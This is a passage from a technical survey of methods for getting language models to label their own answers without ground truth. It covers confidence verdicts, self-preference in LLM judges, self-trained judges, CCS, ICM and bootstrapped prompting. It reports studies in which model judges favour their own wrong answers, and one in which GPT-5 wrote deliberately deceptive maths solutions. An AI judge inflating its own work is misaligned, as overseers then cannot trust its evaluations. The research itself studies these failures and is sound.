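The TriviaQA groups also give a rough idea of how accurate labels from these verdicts would be. In the original model, seven of the ten groups have an average confidence above 0.5. Labelling all the answers in them "correct" gives a precision of about 69% and a false-positive rate of about 48%. In the fine-tuned model, five groups pass the same threshold, and labelling their answers "correct" gives a precision of about 86% and a false-positive rate of about 15%.

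Changing a confidence threshold has little effect when most scores are close to 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a lookup from 25.0% to only 30.6% in the original model, but from 1.6% to 83.5% in the fine-tuned one.

A developer can instead rank the answers and accept a fixed share. Accepting the top half of the original model's answers would raise precision to about 80% and cut the false-positive rate to about 22%, with no extra training. But the best share to accept depends on how often the model is right, which the developer doesn't know without ground truth.

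The wording of the question can greatly affect the model's verdicts. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judge their own answers under instructions that reversed the usual meaning of the reply. The reversal lowered the AUROC of the verdicts by 0.127 on average.

| Instruction | AUROC of the verdict | AUROC of a probe |
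|---|---|---|
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.781 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.787 |
| "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.809 |
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.665 | 0.802 |

The last column comes from a probe on the model's internal activations. Jang and colleagues compared the activations for the same answer under different instructions, found the directions in which they differed, and removed these from the probe. That step needs no ground truth, though they trained the probe itself on answers marked right or wrong. The probe's steady scores suggest that the activations still separate right answers from wrong ones, and that the model fails when it has to turn this information into an awkward reply. A developer who wants self-labels should therefore ask a plain question to which "Yes" means the answer is right.

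Asking the model whether its answer is correct also seems to add information. A probe that read the activations at the end of the answer had an AUROC of 0.741, while one that read them after the question had an AUROC of 0.812.

The language of the instruction that asks for the verdict has a small effect on average but can reverse the verdict on an individual answer. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) varied the languages of the question, answer and instruction separately, collecting over six million verdicts from ten models in six languages. Each answer stayed the same while the instruction changed language, so any difference in the score came from the instruction. Average AUROC varied by at most 0.02 across instruction languages, and calibration error (ECE) by up to 0.04. Calibration was best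 with French instructions and worst with Korean or Chinese ones. However, one correct French answer scored 1.00 under English or French instructions and below 0.001 under Chinese or Hindi ones.

AUROC rose by about 0.02 to 0.03 on two of the three tests when the answer matched the language of the question or, separately, the language of the instruction. Calibration did not improve and was poor throughout, with an average ECE between 0.27 and 0.37.

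Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, how likely they were to answer it correctly. For training, they sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and marked them against the answer key. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.606 on story completion. Like semantic entropy, this score is the same for every rollout on a question, so it cannot separate the right rollouts from the wrong ones.

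### Preference for the model's own text

A model may not be neutral when it judges its own answer. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model compared its own summary of a news article with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote each. If two models judge by the same standards, their preferences for their own summaries should add up to 1. For example, if one gives its own summary 0.6, the other should give its own 0.4. The sums were above 1, so the models favored their own summaries.

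GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, the models' preference for that text increased with their ability to recognise it. The researchers suspect that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledge that the correlation does not prove it. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so they averaged over both orders.

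A model that prefers its own summary may have written the better one, and there is no answer key to check this against. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check the answers. Each of 11 models compared its answers with those of seven others, and the analysis used the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. Models that solved more problems were also better judges. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on the mathematics set MATH-500, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time.

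These two figures are compatible. If the model's own answer is right in 96 of 100 pairs, and the model chooses its own answer in all 96 of those and in 86% of the other four, then 96.5% of its choices in its own favour are right. The first figure is high mainly because the model is seldom wrong, so it is a poor measure of how well the model catches its own errors.

A judge might also choose a wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. Where a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with a similarly poor answer from another model, and computed

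Δ = s(own answer) − s(other model's answer),

where s is the probability that the judge prefers the poor answer to the same better one. A positive Δ means that the judge favours its own answer more than the quality of the answers can explain.

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 32.9%, 4.7 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1%, 20.0 points more than it gave others', but this was measured on only 20 problems. Larger models tended to show more of the remaining bias.

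This result changes the explanation for the errors but does not make self-labels more reliable. A label is false whenever the judge accepts its own wrong answer, even if it would have accepted the same answer from another model. The control does not change the total rate at which the judge accepts its own wrong answers, which is the rate that matters for self-labels.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes judges less likely to favour their own wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that judges did so less often when they reasoned at length before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects with their control in place, and Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more after reasoning. Reasoning also makes the probability of "Yes" harder to interpret, because it depends on a single chain of reasoning. Another chain may lead to a different verdict, so a developer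 would need to average over several.

Newer models show little self-preference when they do not know who wrote what. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, pick 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale, and seven of the ten rated their own higher on average. The researchers then adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, and left out two judges that barely told the selections apart (at least 81% of their ratings for every criterion fell on two neighbouring scores). After these changes, the average advantage models gave their own selections shrank to 0.003 points.

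The bias returned when the selections carried author labels. The judges gave an average of about 4.9 to selections labelled "your own selection" and about 4.5 to the same selections labelled "another language model". The actual author made almost no difference, and all ten judges shifted in the same direction. These were ratings of taste, so the effect on judgements of correctness may differ. Still, a prompt for self-labels should probably not mention who wrote the answer. The procedure of Xie and colleagues may indicate the author indirectly, because the answer appears in the conversation as the model's own reply.

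Having another model from the same family judge the answer may not remove the bias either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behave like them.

### Judges trained on deliberately worsened answers

A developer can also train the model to judge better. This normally takes pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, had the model make the pairs itself, by spoiling some of its own answers. They worked with Llama-3.2-11B, a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. For descriptions and other long answers, the procedure runs as follows:

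1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. It changes one or two details in the second answer, keeping the style and length, so that the first answer should be the better one.
3. Acting as judge, it compares the two answers in both orders and explains each choice.
4. The researchers keep the pair only if the judge prefers the unaltered answer both times, and train the model on the explanations and choices.

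They repeated this four times, each time using the newly trained judge. In one example, a "bustling downtown area with modern skyscrapers" becomes a quiet suburb with colonial buildings. For questions with short answers, they instead sampled 16 rollouts and, if at least five gave the most common answer, paired that answer with a different one.

Lin and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on VL-RewardBench, a test for judges of this kind. Their detailed results show a rise from 0.383 to 0.538, averaged over three categories. The judge chooses between two answers, so random choices would score about 0.5, and most of the gain only raised the judge from below chance to roughly chance. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 0.536 on the same test. The largest improvements were in following general instructions and detecting invented details. On a second test,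 Multimodal RewardBench, accuracy rose only from 0.499 to 0.539.

Majority answers made better training pairs than true answers. On the two categories where short answers matter most, judges trained on majority pairs scored about 9% higher. One reason is that more majority pairs passed the filter, and the lead shrank when the researchers used equal amounts of data. They also suspect that a judge can choose the right answer for a bad reason. In one case, the judge preferred the correct transcription of a number because that answer described the font and colour, and it missed the extra zero in the other answer.

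The model introduces deliberate errors on request, and the judge can catch one by detecting a detail that conflicts with its own interpretation of the picture. A natural error, however, may be part of that interpretation. If the model consistently misidentifies a red bus as blue, both answers may call it blue, and training on the pair won't help the judge detect the mistake. If the alteration happens to change "blue" to "red", the answer labelled as worse has the right colour. The judge may still prefer the other answer whichever order they appear in, in which case the pair passes the filter and training reinforces the mistake.

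The filter also removed the hardest cases, because it was likely to drop any pair with an error that the judge could not detect. Only 19% of the training data passed the filter with the first judge, and 43% passed with the last.

Lin and colleagues note that changing details cannot reproduce errors in logic, so they used majority answers for short questions. This has the same weakness as voting, because a consistent error becomes the preferred answer. They also did not ask the model to write biased or toxic answers, and the judge's accuracy on safety questions rose only from 0.317 to 0.329.

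## Labels from coherence across many statements

A vote or a verdict deals with one question at a time. A developer can instead look for the set of true/false labels that fits together best across a large collection of statements. This relies on true statements supporting one another, so that the correct labels form the most coherent set. If so, the procedure could reject an answer that the model gives every time but that conflicts with other things the model has learned.

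### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a probe on the model's internal activations, without using correct answers or the text that the model writes. For each yes-or-no question, it builds a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", exactly one of which is true.

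The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. The probe then turns each text's activations into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over the questions:

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

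L_confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the confidence term pushes one of the two towards 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to decide the final label. For 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the label is "Yes".

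Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets of questions with two possible answers. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted to split evenly between the two options. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

The labels from CCS may also differ from the model's written answers. When the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the unfamiliar prompt, rather than the false answers in it, may have caused the drop, because correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way.

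The two loss terms do not determine which label means "true". If a probe gives the two texts 0.9 and 0.1, swapping the values leaves the loss unchanged, so an otherwise perfect probe could label every true statement false. Burns and colleagues tried both directions on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy, so the published figures depend on a small amount of ground truth. They outline a way to choose the direction without ground truth, using statements joined by "and", but their evaluation didn't use it. Choosing the better direction would raise the average accuracy of a probe that guesses at random only from 50% to about 52% on 400 questions, but it would raise the accuracy of a probe with reversed labels from 29% to 71%.

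### Features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, can satisfy both conditions as well as truth does. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for those that don't, and take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

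This proves that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one, the probes were meant to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to separate the two words perfectly.

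In a more natural version, the prompt introduced an expert called Alice and gave her opinion of each review, again chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion, though the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have learned only whether her word matched the one at the end of the text. Another experiment, on the topics of short texts, never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question, but its examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies, while doing well on other topics.

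The consistency condition also contributes little to the method's accuracy. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler probe without this condition, and it reached 70.1% accuracy. That probe uses the direction in which the differences between paired texts vary most. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. They expect later methods to have similar problems, because a model has to represent what people believe to predict text, and those beliefs can be consistent too.

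### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tries to overcome this problem with the stronger requirement that the model be able to predict each label from all the others. The method, called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses a pretrained model, one that has only learned to predict text. Each item is a claim followed by "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with "True" or "False".

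The first part of the score is mutual predictability,

P(D) = Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all other items and their labels),

where D is the labelled set, x_i is an item and y_i its label. To compute each term, ICM puts the other items and labels into the prompt as examples and takes the model's probability for the remaining label. P(D) is close to 0 when the labels predict one another well, and becomes more negative as they do so less well.

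Labels are also easy to predict when they are all the same. ICM therefore applies a rule, supplied by the researchers, about which labels contradict each other. For instance, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be true, and neither can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". I(D) counts the contradictions, with each pair counted in both orders. The full score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D),

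where α is the weight of mutual predictability. The researchers start with α = 50 and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

A set of 2,560 statements, the size used for two of the tests, has 2^2560 possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM looks for a good one in small steps:

1. Give random labels to a few items, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another item, which may already have a label. Unlabelled items that the rule links to labelled ones are much more likely to come up.
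3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable, given the current labelled set.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every permitted combination of labels for the two items and keep the one with the highest U.
5. Keep the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T).
6. Return to step 2.

T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, which is called simulated annealing. The search has an 82% chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 2 at the start, and about a 21% chance after 1,000 steps. This lets it leave a poor set of labels early on. It can also relabel items later, which makes the method fairly robust to a bad start. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one test dropped only moderately.

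### A four-item example

The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The first two statements cannot both be true or both be false, and the same holds for the last two. The table gives the scores of four labellings for α = 50. The probabilities in the second column are invented, and for simplicity all four labels in a labelling have the same probability.

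| What the labels assert | Probability of each label, given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Lying and hacking are more harmless | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| Honesty and hacking are more harmless | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| All four statements are true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

For the top row, P(D) is 4 · ln 0.90 = −0.42, and U is 50 · (−0.42) − 0 = −21.1 before rounding. Labelling everything true gets the best score despite its two contradictions, because their penalty is only 4, while P(D) is multiplied by 50. At α = 10, the sensible labelling would score higher, at −4.2 against −6.1. The researchers also found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so they added the repairs in step 4. Once the repairs exclude the all-true labelling, the sensible one has the highest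 score.

The labelling that favours lying and hacking has no contradictions either. ICM rejects it only because the pretrained model associates "harmless" with honesty and working code. The model's associations with the task description therefore determine which way round the labels go, so ICM doesn't need test answers to choose the direction.

### Results

The researchers compared models trained on different kinds of labels. The GSM8K task here is to judge whether a given solution is correct. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and Alpaca asks which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. The last task is to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives the models' accuracy on new test items, so it measures the labels only indirectly.

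| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not tested |

The reference labels are correct answers except on Alpaca, where each comes from a single annotator. The Alpaca test answers are majority votes of four people, so ICM beat noisy single-annotator labels there rather than ground truth. The CCS figures are for the best layer of the model and the better direction, both chosen by accuracy.

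Predicting the author's gender tested ICM on a task that models do better than people. Five annotators were right on about 60% of the test pairs, so human labels would have been a poor guide. ICM reached 80% without them, matching the accuracy obtained with correct labels.

The errors in ICM's labels also do less damage than random ones. When the researchers randomly corrupted correct labels until they were as accurate as ICM's, the models that learned from them did substantially worse. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for survey opinions and personal preferences, where the right label is whatever a particular group or persona would choose. On one opinion survey, ICM labels led to 71.7% accuracy and true labels to 71.2%, while labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent did worse. But people who disagree can each have coherent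 opinions, so a set of labels can be coherent without describing facts.

The researchers had to change the method for the assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet because thousands of long conversations don't fit in one prompt. They split 5,000 pairs of replies into parts, trained the model on all but one part, used it to relabel the part left out, and repeated this for each part. The judge trained on these labels then supplied the reward for training the assistant. A judge based on Claude 4 Opus rated this assistant about equal overall to one trained with human labels, but better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

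The judges used in training differed more. On RewardBench, a test for such judges, the Claude 4 Sonnet judge trained on ICM labels scored 0.79, lower than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two of the harder parts of the test, most judges scored close to chance, but the one trained on human labels reached 0.66. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM labels did slightly better than human labels. The authors attribute the weaker results to limits in what the pretrained model already knows, which human labels can add to.

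### What people still supply

ICM fails when the model has no basis for inferring what the labels should mean. The researchers made pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM's labels were no more accurate than chance. The researchers' preference was consistent, but ICM could not discover it because the model does not judge poems by whether they mention the sun. The paper describes such a concept as not "salient" to the model.

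A person therefore has to describe the task in words that the model associates with the right concept. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the work, that ICM gives limited control over how the trained model behaves, so people still need to supply a task description or a written set of principles. People also supply the rule about contradictions, without which ICM almost always gave every Alpaca item the same label.

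On TruthfulQA, the rule may have revealed some of the correct labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that the rule counts the labels of two responses to a question as consistent only if they match when the true labels match and differ when the true labels differ. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. A group of mutually exclusive responses to it all have the same true label, so the rule counts their labels as consistent only if they are all true or all false. If the model recognises one as false, it gets the others right as well. This probably doesn't explain most of the 90.9%, since removing the rule made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse.

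### Bootstrapped prompting

Much simpler procedures can produce similar results. In bootstrapped few-shot labelling, the model first labels some statements without examples. It then labels more statements with eight of those labelled statements in the prompt, and the newly labelled statements become the examples for the next round. The procedure does not calculate a coherence score. Shrivastava and colleagues ran two rounds and then tested the model with 128 examples in the prompt.

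This brought the model close to its performance with correct labels in the prompt. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label already came within one percentage point of correctly labeled examples, so there was little room to improve. On GSM8K, random labels reached about 61% and correct ones about 68%, and it took two rounds of bootstrapping to make up most of the difference. Fine-tuning on the model's first guesses, after removing contradictions, also almost matched correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA.

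Part of the original gain may come from a weak starting point. The prompts for ICM ended in a space, and pretrained Llama models tend to continue such prompts with a number. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model wrote a distance from Spain. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% with no examples, ten points more than the original experiment. This left little room for any labelling method to improve the result.

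They also had difficulty reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before all 256 items had labels. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have required ground truth. They used the original code, and ICM's developers confirmed the settings. ICM also takes a lot of compute, because each step recomputes the probability of every label in the set. Labelling 256 items takes at least 256 · 128, or about 33,000, runs of the model, and hours on four H200 processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

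The simple methods and ICM may not match correct labels at larger scale. With more than ten times as much training data, correct labels improved fine-tuning by about ten points on GSM8K and Alpaca. The simple methods gained less, usually nothing, and some runs collapsed to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM on the larger sets.

### Where the information comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why such different procedures give similar results. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, and so on as

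χ = Σ log₂ P(a_n | a₁, …, a_(n−1)),

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the answers together. ICM optimises a close variant, in which each label depends on all the others and not only on the earlier ones. Bootstrapping approximates drawing whole sets of answers in proportion to their joint probability.

In one of their examples, a model gives a probability of 0.30 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It splits the remaining 0.70 equally among four pairs, which have mustard or another sauce on burgers and ketchup or another sauce on fries. Mayonnaise is not the best guess for either food alone, because mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a probability of 0.35. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, since each of the others has only 0.175. A search for coherence can therefore reject the most probable answer to each single question.

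The probabilities come from pretraining, so the supervision really comes from the text the model trained on. Qiu and colleagues argue that a coherent but false set of answers will usually score lower because it conflicts with that text. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth, and it seems least likely to be enough for misconceptions that people often repeat. They also prove a lower bound on accuracy when some true labels are available, and show that the bound is highest when the model's probabilities match the process that produced the true answers. They note that this doesn't prove the method works best in practice.

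Coherence sometimes reveals errors that a verdict misses. Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to advanced maths problems and for "incorrect but convincing" ones, then scored both with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it scored each solution alone. But honest solutions to related problems raised one another's probability more than deceptive ones did, and a score based on this difference distinguished the two kinds. GPT-5 wrote these errors on request, so the score may not work as well on natural mistakes.

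Too much optimisation can also lower accuracy. In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems using its other answers. Accuracy averaged 24.9% at the start and 35.6% after 40 rounds, but the best round of each run, typically around the twentieth, averaged 45.9%. Some of that difference is luck, because picking the best of many noisy measurements inflates the average. Even so, a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop the revisions.

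### Tests on less convenient data

The usual benchmarks make the task easier than it would be in practice because they seldom contain a feature more prominent than truth, have similar numbers of true and false items, and include only items with a definite answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without these advantages and tested CCS, other probes and bootstrapped prompting on Llama 3.1 models. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it takes less compute and is about as accurate on the standard tests, so their results are only indirect evidence about ICM.

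In a test of prominent features, the model was shown two solutions to a GSM8K problem, one of them correct, along with a sentence such as "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is 12". The professor's answer matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Adding this sentence cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion is probably the most prominent feature for the model.

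Features that occur naturally in the data had a similar effect. When the prompt asked whether political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The only exceptions were probes that combined many directions in the activations. When the task was to find sexually explicit comments from news sites, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting avoided this error, but not the political one. A clear task description, which ICM also relies on, was therefore not enough to make the methods label the intended feature.

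The probes did this badly even though Canavan and colleagues used ground truth to make two choices that a developer without an answer key could not make. They chose whichever direction gave each unsupervised probe the higher test AUROC, as with the original CCS. They also chose the layer on which CCS worked best for the unmodified maths problems.

CCS in particular should do worse when the training set has unequal numbers of true and false items. If every claim in the set is correct, every text ending in "Yes" is true and every text ending in "No" is false. CCS subtracts each group's average to remove information about the last word, which should then remove the information about truth as well. On GSM8K, CCS did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. By the same reasoning, it should also have done worse when they were all incorrect, but it did at least as well as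 with a balanced set. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and have no explanation for it.

One test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and opinions in between. The test measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the maths solutions. This share would be near 100% if all the opinions got similar middling scores, and exactly 50% if both kinds of item had the same distribution of scores. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but the share was below 60% for every method that had no ground truth for this task.

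The methods failed in different ways. Some of the probes mainly learned to tell maths from politics. In a shorter account of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add that bootstrapped prompting labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are highly coherent because one rule predicts them all, so a developer who checked only their coherence would have no reason to doubt them.

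## Which errors self-made labels miss

Votes, verdicts and coherence scores fail on different answers, but they are all limited by being computed from the model alone. Suppose that two worlds contain the same language model, with the same weights, and differ only in which sport Masahito Noto plays. Noto plays baseball in one world and football in the other. When asked which sport Noto plays, the model answers "baseball" in both. Any label computed from the model alone is also the same in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. Sampling a thousand rollouts or asking for a longer chain of reasoning doesn't help, because the model behaves the same way in both worlds.

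The argument extends to sets of questions. A set of n yes-or-no questions has 2^n possible answer keys, and any given label agrees with exactly half of them. Averaged over all the keys, every self-labelling procedure is therefore right 50% of the time. Real procedures do better because the real answer key is not random and the model's training text contains information about it.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) contains a more general proof, for classifiers applied to a new kind of data, such as pictures from a different camera. Without true labels for the new data, a developer can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only by making assumptions about how the data have changed that are strong enough to leave a single possible relation between inputs and true answers. So no method of estimating accuracy without true labels works for every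 kind of change.

In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) applies the two-worlds argument to calibration. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is 0 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.8 if it is never right. The questions, answers and confidences can be identical in both cases, so any estimate of the error made without ground truth is off by at least 0.4 in one of them. Wang's general bound is 0.5, which requires an extreme case, such as a model that states 0% confidence and is always right.

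Wang's conclusion that self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration applies to the worst case. In tests of three models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, confidence rose with accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95, but it was a much less reliable guide to the gap between confidence and accuracy. The worst-case result also applies when a second model does the judging, since both models could be the same in two worlds where the correct answers differ.

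### What extra computation can recover

Self-labels can still be more accurate than single answers, because a single answer may use only part of what the model knows. If a model gives 381 as the product of 17 and 23, it can try again by adding 17 · 20 = 340 and 17 · 3 = 51, which gives 391. Arithmetic determines the product, and in mathematics generally, enough correct computation could settle the label without outside evidence. The practical question is whether the model does that computation. By contrast, the model cannot derive Noto's sport and has to have learned it.

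How much a self-made label can reveal therefore depends on the cause of the error. If the model never learned a fact, further computation can at best show that it is guessing. A vote will expose the guesses if they vary, but the model may make the same guess every time. If the model learned something false, such as a popular myth, its verdict and its answers to related questions may all support the mistake. If it learned the truth but didn't use it, rewording the question or letting the model reason for longer may produce the right answer. A developer who sees the same wrong answer ten times cannot tell from the repetition alone which of these happened.

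Unused knowledge seems to be common for simple facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 language models on facts from Wikipedia and distinguished facts a model had not stored from facts it had stored but failed to recall. The strongest models had stored more than 95% of the facts, so recall was the main obstacle. Failures were concentrated among rare facts and reversed questions, which ask for a fact in the opposite direction from how it probably appeared in the training data. A model might name an author's book but fail to name the book's author. Models recalled more when they reasoned before answering.

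This is encouraging for self-labels, since a labelling procedure may retrieve knowledge that the model didn't use in its answer. But the 95% is for single facts from Wikipedia, which probably appear often in training data, and it may be much lower for specialist or recent information. A model may also store a fact but not retrieve it when asked for a verdict. If it failed to retrieve the fact when answering the question, it may fail again for the same reason, and the wrong answer will be labelled correct.

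### Repeated and scattered errors

It is easier to see whether an error repeats than to find its source. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan et al., 2026) compares repeated and scattered errors in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 write from left to right, like most language models. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over many steps. Each model answered questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA three times.

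The researchers counted a question as an error if none of the three answers contained the correct answer. They called the error repeated if at least two of the answers matched, and scattered if all three differed. The question about Noto, whose sport is football, comes from this study. LLaDA answered "baseball" all three times, which is a repeated error. It made a scattered error when asked who composed "The Mission", answering "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors" instead of Ennio Morricone.

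Disagreement among the three answers to a question distinguished scattered errors from correct answers with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.96. For repeated errors, the AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.55. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the wrong answers tended to agree with one another more than the correct ones did. This is partly a result of the scoring. A question did not count as an error if any of its three answers was right, so the comparison group included some questions whose answers disagreed.

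Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is circular. They used agreement to define repeated errors, then tested whether disagreement could detect them. The two measures had correlations of −0.94 to −1.00, so a large gap was almost inevitable. The gap shows what a vote misses, but it isn't independent evidence that repeated errors are harder to detect by other means.

They therefore kept the two groups and changed the detector. One new score measured how much the wording of the full responses varied, and another used a small embedding model to measure how much their meaning varied. Scattered errors were still easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and question set. The gap in AUROC was 0.13 to 0.29 for wording and 0.08 to 0.26 for meaning, compared with 0.35 to 0.46 for the original score.

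These scores still measure variation among the same three responses. For a stricter test, the researchers took 18 responses from LLaDA to each of 150 questions, then used half to classify the errors and half to score them. The gap remained on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but on PopQA it shrank to 0.065 for wording and 0.019 for meaning. With so few questions, chance could have made the PopQA gap look smaller or larger than it is.

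The last control did not compare responses. The researchers trained a detector on single responses, using a diffusion model's record of when each word was fixed and with what confidence. It reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors, so these errors can be detected better than chance. They were harder to detect than scattered errors in every case, but for Dream the difference was statistically significant on only one of the three question sets. The detector was also trained with ground truth, which self-labels are made without.

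### How common repeated errors are

Repeated errors made up 59% to 77% of all errors for LLaDA, Qwen and Llama, but only 16% to 30% for Dream. This strongly affects how good a detector looks. Its overall AUROC is a weighted average,

AUROC = π · AUROC_repeated + (1 − π) · AUROC_scattered,

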